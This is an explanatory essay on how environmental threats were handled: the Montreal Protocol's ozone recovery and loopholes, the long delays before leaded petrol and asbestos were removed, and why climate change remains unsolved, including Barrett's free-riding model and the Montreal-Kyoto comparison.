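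To estimate what the treaty prevented, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues published a simulation in 2009 of a world in which nobody ever regulated these chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. Compared with 1980, 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060 the radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in northern summers. In Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), the atmospheric scientist Laura Revell says that emissions at the rate of the 1970s and early 1980s would have destroyed almost the entire ozone layer by the middle of this century. That is a greater loss than Newman's simulation found, even though the simulation assumed that production kept growing.

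The simulation removes the treaty, the American spray can ban, and any laws that countries might later have passed on their own. American officials calculated in the 1980s that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more to the United States than the controls would cost, even if no other country joined in, so some further cuts would probably have happened without the treaty. But laws in a few rich countries would not have stopped hundreds of millions of people in China and India from getting refrigerators that ran on CFCs. The treaty's own contribution was smaller than the simulation suggests, but probably still very large.

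### Why the hole was so large in 2026

Nearly four decades into the treaty, the 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA measured an average area of 9.6 million square miles between 7 September and 13 October, more than twice the area of the United States. In 2025, the average over the same weeks was 7.23 million square miles, and the hole was the fifth smallest since 1992.

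The weather can explain a jump of a third in one year, whereas chemical concentrations change too slowly and are falling. Large waves in the atmosphere normally rise from below and disturb the polar vortex. In August and September 2026 these waves were especially weak, according to the NOAA scientist Amy Butler, so the strongest winds stayed several degrees of latitude further from the pole than usual and enclosed a larger area of air cold enough for the damaging clouds. Newman estimates that with the chemical levels of 2000 the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger. The actual hole was also less severe than the record holes of ten or twenty years ago, in that more ozone remained inside it.

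A small hole in one season, like a large one, is weak evidence about the trend. WMO said the small 2025 hole confirmed the recovery, and Newman says the hole has been forming later in the season, which he takes as a sign of healing. But WMO's ozone bulletin (2026) describes a relatively early onset of ozone loss in 2025. In *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* (Kovac, 2026), Suzanne Paulson of the University of California, Los Angeles, says that the hole has stopped getting worse but has been healing more slowly than scientists predicted. Steinbrecht (2026) notes that the steady fall in chlorine and bromine has hardly affected the year-to-year swings in ozone, so that fall is still the best evidence that the treaty is working.

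### Cheating and a loophole

By 2010 even developing countries were supposed to have stopped making CFCs. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air, a gas used mainly in foam, had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. The rate at which the gas breaks down had not changed much, so somebody had to be emitting more. The team estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, while countries were reporting almost no production.

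The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found foam makers in China who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. Scientists used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions were back to about their earlier level. The episode probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. The earlier gains lasted because people kept monitoring emissions after most of the public had lost interest.

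Feedstocks are a harder problem because the treaty exempts them. These are ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other products, such as plastics and newer refrigerants. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that negotiators assumed only 0.5% would escape into the air. They also expected production to decline, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), which reports the study's findings. Feedstock use instead rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes.

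Both errors led the negotiators to underestimate emissions. For every 100 tonnes used in 2000, their assumption implied half a tonne of emissions. By 2024, use had grown to 263 tonnes for every 100 used in 2000, and 3.6% of that is about 9.5 tonnes, or nineteen times as much. Reimann and colleagues estimate that at current rates these emissions would delay the recovery of the ozone layer at middle latitudes by about seven years, with a range of six to eleven, to around 2073. Without the delay, their date would be 2066. The 2022 assessment gave 2040 for most of the world, so the two must define recovery differently, which makes the seven-year delay a more useful figure than the date.

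The treaty's members know about the loophole but have been slow to act on it. They postponed a decision on feedstocks at their November 2025 meeting, according to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations.

### Replacements that warmed the climate

The first replacements for CFCs, called HCFCs, also damaged ozone, though less, so countries began phasing them out too. Companies moved on to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer, but are powerful greenhouse gases. CFCs are too, so phasing them out had slowed global warming, and HFCs threatened to undo part of that gain. By 2016 HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year, partly because HFCs were replacing the older gases and more people were buying air conditioners. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) gives a projection in which yearly HFC emissions, without controls,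 almost triple between 2020 and 2050, from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to 4.26 billion.

After seven years of negotiations, members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016 to cut HFCs as well, although HFCs do not harm ozone and the treaty existed to protect it. Using the treaty made practical sense because it already regulated the same companies and kinds of equipment and already had a fund. Rich countries began cutting in 2019. Most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024 and must start cutting in 2029, while a smaller group that includes India must freeze its use in 2028 and start cutting in 2032. The final cuts are 80% or 85%, depending on the group, and the last deadline is 2047.

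The early results are good. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and 175 of the treaty's 198 members have ratified the amendment. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. In November 2026, the head of the Ozone Secretariat gave a larger figure of up to 1°C, which includes the benefits of more efficient cooling equipment. HFCs are still hard to replace in some uses. Makers of asthma inhalers have to test any new propellant to strict safety standards, and aircraft fire extinguishers don't yet have a fully adequate alternative.

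Reporting is a weak point here too. The atmosphere contains more HFC-23, one of the most potent gases the treaty covers, than countries' reports can account for. According to the Ozone Secretariat, members responded at their November 2026 meeting by encouraging countries to share measurements voluntarily and asking the scientific panel for more analysis. This response was much milder than the one that followed the discovery about CFC-11, when the evidence pointed to particular provinces.

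### Fewer stations to watch the air

Scientists need instruments downwind of a gas's source to find out where it comes from. They could trace part of the increase in CFC-11 to eastern China because South Korea and Japan had stations nearby, but they never located the source of much of the rest, partly because large areas of the world have no suitable stations. In September 2026, WMO said that the ground network that tracks the ozone layer itself is shrinking (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). In November, members of the treaty discussed building stations to measure the controlled gases in regions that lack them, particularly in the Global South. They agreed that the gaps mattered but not on how the host countries would run the stations, and the meeting ended without a decision.

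## Why did lead in petrol and asbestos stay in use after the warnings?

Rich countries ended nearly all their production of CFCs within 22 years of the first warning. Leaded petrol and asbestos stayed on sale much longer after warnings about them. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and the first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898. Historians of both products mostly blame the companies that sold them. Company documents support much of this, but the dates suggest that other factors mattered too.

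### The 1925 hearing on leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, was looking for a way to stop engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites too early in the cylinder. Knock kept carmakers from building more powerful engines. On 9 December his laboratory tried a fuel containing tetraethyl lead, and according to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* (2021) the engine immediately ran more quietly and with more power. A penny's worth of the additive was enough to treat a gallon of petrol. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil sold the additive through a new company, the Ethyl Corporation, and kept the word "lead" out of its name and advertising.

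Scientists warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. One official there wanted experiments, but a colleague objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on the industry's data. The industry had no data, as Thomas Midgley of General Motors told the Surgeon General, but he added that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

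In late October 1924, five of the 49 men who worked on the lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died and 35 became seriously ill, according to Rosner and Markowitz in *A 'Gift of God'?*. Many of the victims hallucinated. Men had also died at two other plants. Rosner and Markowitz count at least 11 deaths in total, while Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, counts at least 19. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol, and on 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference in Washington on whether it endangered the public.

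At a 1925 US government conference on leaded petrol, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly every driver would be using the fuel before the government noticed. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" because it saved oil, which many people then expected to run short. Most of the public health experts there thought a ban required proof of harm. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated.

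The committee had seven months and studied 252 people, of whom 134 drove or serviced cars running on leaded petrol. A study like this could detect quick, severe poisoning in adults but not the effects of decades of small doses on children. For street exposure, the committee used an estimate of 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air, based partly on a test at the Ethyl Corporation in which most of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik argues that lead would build up in an engine only at first. In 1977, with far more traffic, the air in Philadelphia contained 1.3 to 1.6 micrograms per cubic metre.

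In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer use might still cause chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for further studies, but Congress never did.

### The alternatives to lead

Midgley told a meeting of chemists in 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material available that could prevent knock. He knew this was false, because in 1921 he had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on a blend with 30% alcohol and had praised alcohol's "tremendous advantages". Two dozen other industrial countries already used alternatives, mostly alcohol blends. The conference was supposed to discuss such alternatives over several days but ended after one day.

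Whether alcohol was a practical substitute for lead depended on its price. Midgley thought alcohol from farm waste would cost $2 a gallon. At that price, the alcohol in a 20% blend would cost 40 cents per gallon of fuel, compared with a penny for lead. Ford, a rival of General Motors, told a member of the committee that alcohol cost only 10 to 20 cents a gallon. The alcohol would then have cost 2 to 4 cents per gallon of the blend and replaced a fifth of the petrol, so avoiding lead would have cost drivers little. Some alternatives had their own dangers, however. Benzene, another known additive, turned out to cause cancer.

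### Forty years of industry research

For the next four decades the industry paid for nearly all research on leaded petrol. Robert Kehoe, the medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, led this research and ran an industry-funded university laboratory. Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural. When critics objected that everyone in the plant was breathing the fumes, he tested farmers outside Mexico City and found lead in them too. He also held that lead did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults.

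Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered the error in the 1950s and 1960s while trying to measure the age of the Earth. Lead from everything around him, including his own hair, contaminated his samples, so he developed much cleaner methods. He then examined old ice from Greenland, fish from the deep Pacific and ancient mummies. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that he and his colleagues found about 600 times as much lead in modern people as in their preindustrial ancestors. Kehoe's Mexican farmers were therefore poor controls, because a comparison between people who have all absorbed lead will miss any harm they share.

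Patterson's work showed that the exposure was unnatural but not how much damage it did. The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman looked for damage in children by measuring lead in their baby teeth, which record years of exposure, whereas blood mostly shows recent exposure. In a 1979 study of more than 2,000 children, those with more lead did worse on IQ tests. Needleman and Gee put the average loss at 5 points, which companies dismissed as small. But if a population's average IQ falls from 100 to 95 and the spread stays the same, the share of people below 70 rises from 2.3% to 4.8%, and the share above 130 falls from 2.3% to 1%.

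### How lead came out of petrol

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut several exhaust gases by 90%. They planned to use catalytic converters, which contain platinum that lead ruins. General Motors, which had sold its share in the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, now wanted unleaded fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required petrol stations to sell it for the new cars, and in December 1973 also ordered a gradual cut in the lead in all petrol, to protect health. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, officials feared that somebody would invent a converter without platinum, which would remove the technical reason for taking lead out of petrol.

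The Ethyl Corporation and DuPont sued. A panel of judges rejected the health rule in 1974, but the full appeals court restored it in 1976, holding that the agency could act before anyone had proved actual harm. The average lead content of a gallon fell from 2.2 grams in 1973 to at most 0.1 grams from January 1986, a cut of 95%. A ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles followed in 1996.

Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead in American petrol dropped by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. *Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that the two fell closely together in national surveys. Among children under six, average blood lead was 16.5 micrograms per decilitre when unleaded petrol arrived in the mid-1970s, and Kovarik puts the 1996 average at 3.6. Manufacturers were also taking lead out of paint and food cans, so petrol doesn't explain the whole decline.

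Michael McFarland and his colleagues estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 each on average. They applied the link between lead and IQ found in studies of children to everyone's likely exposure, so any error in that link carries through to the total. The World Bank calculated in the 1990s that removing lead from petrol would save more than ten times as much in health care as the switch would cost.

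Most other countries moved later. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* (Wilson and Horrocks, 2008) describes how New Zealand took more than two decades to remove lead from petrol, although local research had found harm to children. In July 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for road vehicles. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

### A century of asbestos warnings

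People had good reasons to want asbestos, a fibrous mineral that doesn't burn. Works in Progress' *The asbestos times* describes the fast-growing cities of the late nineteenth century as exceptionally flammable, with crowded buildings full of wood, fabric and open flames. Theatre fires killed more than 2,200 people in the 1870s and 1880s, and one writer claimed in 1919 that asbestos would have saved 95% of them. Asbestos later went into boiler insulation and car brakes too.

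Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people from his workroom. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906 but added that factories were said to be controlling the dust better by then. Gee and Greenberg point out in *Asbestos* that nobody checked on the nine deaths. The inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

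The government ordered a proper study only after further deaths in the 1920s. Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, and Charles Price, a factory inspector, examined 363 asbestos workers and reported in 1930 that a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The rate rose from zero among those with less than four years in the job to 66% among those with at least 20. The true rates were probably higher, because the study left out people who had already quit through illness. Britain introduced dust rules in 1931, but they covered only parts of manufacturing and excluded the people who installed asbestos. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions under them in 37 years.

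Then researchers found that asbestos also caused cancer. In 1955 Richard Doll reported that workers exposed for 20 or more years at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 a South African team showed that 45 of 47 people with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year, had been exposed to asbestos, some only by playing on waste dumps as children. In New York, Irving Selikoff used a trade union's records after a manufacturer refused to show him its own. He examined 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years' exposure and found asbestosis in 339. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

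France banned asbestos in 1997 and Britain in 1999, and the European Union gave its members until 2005 to do the same. In the United States, the EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court struck the ban down in 1991, finding that the agency lacked substantial evidence and had not properly considered less burdensome measures. *Asbestos at Fifth Circuit* (2026) says that the ruling stalled federal regulation for roughly 35 years.

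In 2024, the EPA used powers from a 2016 law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos. It considered rewriting the rule but dropped that plan in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). Borst's *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court* (2026) reports that the agency defended the rule at a June 2026 hearing against industry groups seeking a weaker rule and health groups seeking a stricter one.

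On 19 November 2026 the court that had struck down the first asbestos ban left the new one in force. Judge Engelhardt (2026) wrote in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* that none of the challengers had shown a right to sue, so the court did not decide whether the rule was lawful. He noted that other judges of the same court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule, which leaves some doubt about how secure the ban is. The ban also doesn't cover the asbestos already in American buildings, as the lawyer Gelman (2026) points out in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*.

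World asbestos production has fallen from about 2 million tonnes in 1998 to roughly 1.2 to 1.3 million tonnes a year, mostly from Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil. The World Health Organization estimates that exposure at work kills more than 200,000 people a year. Mesothelioma appears on average about 40 years after first exposure, so deaths stay high long after a ban. In Britain asbestos now kills around 5,000 people a year, compared with an official estimate of about 3,000 in the mid-1990s.

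### How long were the delays?

Effective action on leaded petrol in the United States took 61 years, from 1925 to 1986, and on asbestos in Britain it took 69 years, from 1930 to 1999. These periods run from the first time scientists or doctors presented strong evidence at an official hearing or in a government study to a law that removed nearly all of the product. Other reasonable dates give quite different answers.

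| Product | Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, US | 1925, the conference | 1986, lead cut by 95% | 61 years |
| Lead, US | 1925, the conference | 1975, unleaded cars arrive | 50 years |
| Lead, US | 1965, Patterson's main paper | 1986, lead cut by 95% | 21 years |
| Lead, world | 1925, the conference | 2021, last sales for cars | 96 years |
| Asbestos, UK | 1930, Merewether and Price | 1999, ban | 69 years |
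| Asbestos, UK | 1898, Deane's report | 1999, ban | 101 years |
| Asbestos, UK | 1898, Deane's report | 1931, first dust rules | 33 years |
| Asbestos, UK | 1964, experts accept the cancer link | 1999, ban | 35 years |
| Asbestos, US | 1964, experts accept the cancer link | 2024, chrysotile ban | 60 years |

Needleman and Gee put the delay in removing lead from petrol at 50 to 70 years. In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, Needleman (1998) contrasts the two years it took to put lead into petrol with the 60 years it took to remove it.

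The 1931 date for asbestos is the least convincing end point, because hardly anyone enforced the rules. The date of a ban can be too late, because much of the improvement can come before it. European asbestos imports stayed above 800,000 tonnes a year until 1980 but had fallen to 100,000 by 1993, before the general ban. American use fell from a peak of around 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred by the early 2020s, with no general ban in force for most of that time. A better measure would count the people who got ill because of the delay. One Dutch estimate does this by comparing the 1993 ban with a hypothetical one in 1965, which would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 cases expected between 1969 and 2030. The campaign group Greenpeace commissioned the estimate, so the exact figure needs some caution, but most of those cases did depend on exposure that a 1965 ban could have stopped.

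### How companies manufactured doubt

Manufactured doubt means deliberately making the evidence of harm look weaker than it is. Lawsuits and archives have revealed many of the companies' letters and contracts, so historians can often compare what people said in public with what they wrote in private.

One method was to control the research. General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust from leaded petrol on animals, and in 1924 the Bureau agreed to send its papers to the Ethyl Corporation for "comment, criticism, and approval" before publication. The Bureau also left the word "lead" out of its internal letters. The asbestos company Turner Brothers asked Doll to study its Rochdale workers, and its directors tried to suppress his results when they were unfavourable.

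Another tactic was to pass off paid opinions as independent ones. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, wrote an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* about reports that leaded petrol was completely safe for the public. Readers didn't know that he was a consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. In private he agreed with a colleague that lead did not belong in the human body, but he feared that progress could not continue if lead were restricted on that basis.

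Companies and their allies also insisted that critics prove harm, while doing little to look for it themselves. Hayhurst told the 1925 conference that 27 months of sales should have been long enough for any poisonings to appear. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered rival firms to stop criticising leaded petrol, on the grounds that it was entirely safe.

Scientists who persisted sometimes suffered for it. After Patterson turned down research money from the Ethyl Corporation, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. Randolph Byers, who linked lead poisoning to behaviour problems in children in 1943, was offered funding and then threatened with a lawsuit. In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and in 1991 Needleman faced a second inquiry, which lawyers for the Ethyl Corporation had suggested.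 Both inquiries cleared him, according to Kovarik. Needleman later wrote two of the accounts used here, so he was not a neutral historian, but the contract with the Bureau of Mines and Hayhurst's letters do not depend on his word.

### Which explanation fits the timing?

Much of the uncertainty was real. In 1925 nobody could measure the effect of small doses of lead on a child's intelligence, and doctors couldn't explain why some exposed workers fell ill and others seemed well. Asbestos disease took so long to appear that it was hard to judge whether current dust levels were safe. By the time doctors had counted the cases from one period, factories had usually reduced the dust, and managers could say that the figures described past conditions. Murray had said much the same in 1906. In 1967 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, still argued that a complete ban on asbestos would be ludicrous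 because the material saved more lives than it could endanger.

Uncertainty can excuse a government for not banning leaded petrol in 1925, but it is a poor excuse for failing to fund the studies its own committee had requested. Uncertainty also doesn't explain why people with different interests drew different conclusions from similar evidence. In 1917, British factory officials decided they had too little evidence on asbestos to justify further action. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Insurers can act on suspicion more easily than regulators, who must justify imposing costs on an industry. But the insurers also had a reason to act without waiting for proof, because they would have had to pay for the illnesses.

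The timing of the American lead rules also fits a change in interests better than a change in evidence. The EPA ordered its first cuts three years after General Motors said that its new cars would need unleaded fuel, and six years before Needleman's main study appeared. But the catalytic converter doesn't explain the later cuts, because older cars could still run on leaded petrol, which made up 40% of sales in 1985. In that year and the next, the EPA cut the permitted amount of lead from 1.1 grams to 0.1 grams per gallon, and by then it had strong evidence of harm to children. I think the converter best explains when the phase-out began, and the health evidence best explains why it ended so quickly.

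Manufactured doubt probably mattered most between 1926 and 1965, when hardly anyone outside the industry was studying leaded petrol. It explains less of what happened once independent results were available, as New Zealand's slow phase-out shows. Manufacturers had substitutes for most uses of asbestos by the 1970s, and some American refineries had used mineral wool since the 1940s. But asbestos was cheap because its price left out the cost of the disease, and industry cartels also held back the substitutes. In 1973 an American appeals court made it easier for injured workers to sue manufacturers, and in 1982 Johns Manville, the world's largest asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy to deal with the claims, although it was still making a profit.

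## Why are climate change and antibiotic resistance still unsolved?

Scientists have warned about climate change and antibiotic resistance for decades, and most governments accept the dangers, yet both problems still do great harm. Governments eventually banned leaded petrol and most asbestos, but they can't ban fossil fuels or antibiotics in the same way because billions of people depend on them.

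### Progress on climate change since 1979

In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The foreword to its report warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". In 1988 two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the science for governments.

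Also in 1988, a conference in Toronto proposed cutting the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. By 2004, emissions had risen by 32% (Barrett, 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg adopted the Toronto target for their own emissions, and all four missed it.

Fossil fuels released about 22 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1988 and around 38 billion in 2025. With other greenhouse gases and deforestation included, the 2025 total was equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the latest Emissions Gap Report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. But even flat emissions keep warming the planet, because carbon dioxide builds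 up in the air. To stop the warming, people have to cut emissions nearly to zero or remove as much as they emit.

Clean energy technology has improved much faster than the emissions figures. Electricity from large solar farms cost about 90% less in 2024 than in 2010, and the price of lithium-ion battery packs fell by more than 90% between 2010 and 2025. Since countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions.

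When countries adopted the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for about 4°C of warming, Dawn reports. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered the projection for 2100 under current policies from 3.1°C to 2.8°C, but a third of that drop came from a change in method. The 2026 projection is still 2.8°C.

Countries' pledges would help only a little more. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that the pledges point to 2.6°C of warming this century, up from 2.3–2.5°C in the 2025 report. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, which UNEP had estimated would add about 0.1°C.

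UNEP now says that warming will pass 1.5°C, the most ambitious Paris goal. In its lowest remaining scenario for returning to 1.5°C, warming first peaks at 1.7–1.8°C. That scenario would require emissions to fall 18% below the 2025 level by 2030 and 45% below it by 2035. If countries met all their pledges, emissions would fall by 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035.

People can reasonably call climate change unsolved, because the harm is still growing compared with the past. They can also reasonably call it partly solved compared with what would otherwise have happened, because warming of 2.8°C instead of 4°C would avoid a great deal of damage, if the projections are right.

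### Why countries free ride

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives an example with five identical countries. If a country cuts its emissions, it loses 4 and every country, including itself, gains 3. The table shows what each country ends up with.

| Countries that cut | Each one that cuts gets | Each one that doesn't gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
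| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | – |

The five countries do best as a group if they all cut, because each then gets 11, compared with 0 if none of them cut. But if the other four cut, the fifth gets 12 by not cutting and 11 by cutting. Whatever the others do, a country is better off by 1 if it doesn't cut.

A treaty helps somewhat. Suppose two countries sign one, agreeing to cut only while it benefits them jointly, and each gets 2. If one left, the other would stop cutting too, since a country cutting alone loses more than it gains. Both would then get 0, so both stay. A third country gets 6 by staying out and would get 5 by joining, so it stays out. The treaty stops at two members, and the five countries together get 22 instead of a possible 55.

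In Barrett's model, the number of signatories is the smallest whole number above the cost of a cut divided by its benefit to each country. Here that ratio is 4 ÷ 3, so two countries sign, however many there are. With 200 countries and the same costs and benefits, the world would get only 1% of the possible gain.

A higher cost makes the treaty larger but less useful. If a cut cost 14, all five countries would sign, because the treaty would collapse if any of them left, but each would gain only 1. Barrett concludes that countries can sustain full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it. He argues that this holds even for the ozone layer, because CFCs did so much damage and cost so little to replace that every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no other country did, so a treaty could add less.

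Barrett acknowledges that his model leaves out the large differences in size and wealth between real countries. A more practical version of his argument is that a climate treaty has to get countries to join, get them to comply, and require deep cuts. Improving one of these tends to make the others worse, because a treaty that demands more attracts fewer members.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did none of the three, in Barrett's view. It required rich countries to cut emissions by about 5% on average by 2008–12, and developing countries didn't have to cut. A country that missed its target by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But its next target couldn't be set without its consent, so it could insist on an easy one and cancel out the penalty. Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30% above its target. In 2011, three years after Barrett described this weakness,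 Canada announced it was leaving the treaty.

To work, a treaty has to make countries better off staying in than leaving. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade with countries outside it, but the same method is harder to use for carbon dioxide. Officials can tell whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but they can't tell by looking at a steel beam how much carbon dioxide was emitted to make it, because identical beams can come from factories with very different sources of electricity. Severe trade penalties might also start a trade war, so other countries may not believe a threat to impose them.

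Since January 2026, the European Union has made importers of steel, cement, fertiliser and a few other goods liable for a charge based on the emissions from making them. Such charges, which Barrett's 2008 paper discusses, keep factories from moving to countries with weaker rules, but a country can still benefit from other countries' cuts without making its own.

Barrett recommends splitting the problem into separate agreements for individual gases and industries, each enforced in the way that suits it. In 2008 he suggested that industrial gases such as HFCs would be better controlled under a treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol than under the Kyoto Protocol. Countries did roughly this in 2016, when they added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol itself, and world HFC production has since peaked. This is only one case, but it supports his approach. Barrett and his co-authors (2024) still recommended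 agreements by sector, with access to trade as the reward for joining. The Paris Agreement relies instead on pledges that each country sets for itself.

### Montreal and Kyoto compared

The legal scholar Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, asks why the United States pushed for one treaty and rejected the other. He thinks American officials mostly weighed what each would cost and bring the United States. He reports these estimates from the time, in billions of dollars:

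| Treaty | US benefits | US costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal (1985 dollars) | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| Kyoto (1990 dollars) | 12 | 325 | −313 |

If the United States had carried out the Montreal Protocol's cuts alone, it would still have gained a net $1,352 billion, mostly because fewer Americans would have died of skin cancer. Sunstein assumes that carrying out the Kyoto Protocol alone would have brought the country no benefit. He argues that this difference explains why Ronald Reagan, who was no environmentalist, supported the ozone treaty, and why the Senate voted 95–0 in 1997 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or leave developing countries without commitments.

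The $12 billion figure for Kyoto's benefits is small because the treaty would have done so little to limit climate change. On one estimate, it would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. It left out China and India, and it asked rich countries only to cut their emissions to slightly below 1990 levels. Sunstein cites a much larger estimate, $4 trillion, for the worldwide cost of climate change itself.

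Other countries' promises were also consistent with self-interest. Russia agreed to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level when its economic collapse had already reduced them to 70% of that level. Germany agreed to cut its emissions by 8% when they had already fallen by 10%, largely because East German industry had shrunk after reunification.

The table's two rows are not quite comparable. The Environmental Protection Agency produced the Montreal figures, counted deaths up to 2165 and used a fairly low discount rate, so it gave distant benefits more weight than many economists would. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer produced the Kyoto figures. Their cost estimates ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. Still, Kyoto's estimated benefits would have to be 27 times larger to match the central cost estimate,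 and nearly eight times larger to match the lowest. Sunstein doesn't endorse the figures and uses them only to show what influential people believed.

Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, rejects much of this. He worked in the US government for most of the period and says that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis had much influence on US climate policy. He points instead to a Congress opposed to regulation and to the Bush administration's ties to the oil industry. President Bush reportedly answered "It wouldn't be cool" when one of Magraw's staff asked why he would not sign the Kyoto Protocol.

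Magraw also argues that climate change is too uncertain for such sums to mean much, especially if a major ocean current could shut down. His best objection is that Kyoto was meant as a first step, and developing countries had said they would wait until rich ones showed they would cut emissions. Judging a first step by its own results can be unfair. The 1987 ozone treaty, for example, was also too weak at first, and countries strengthened it within three years. But Kyoto's second round covered only a small share of world emissions, so the senators who doubted that much would follow were largely right.

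His account of how Washington worked weakens Sunstein's argument less than it seems to. Senators didn't need to read a table to object that Kyoto was expensive and left out China, and Sunstein claims only that this kind of rough understanding influenced them.

Orszag and Dinan (2008), of the Congressional Budget Office, point out another difficulty in designing a better treaty. They say a worldwide system of financial incentives to cut emissions would make the cuts cheaper but would be much less likely to change which countries benefit.

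### How much does free riding explain?

The political scientists Aklin and Mildenberger argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that free riding gets too much of the blame for climate change being unsolved. They found that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and whether or not a treaty prevents free riding. They think the real conflict is within countries, between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose, such as coal companies and their workers.

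In *Comment*, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) disputed Aklin and Mildenberger's assumption that countries would respond to one another's cuts if free riding mattered. In the five-country example, a country does best by not cutting whatever the others do, so a free rider wouldn't respond to their cuts. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* that the evidence for free riding is still missing.

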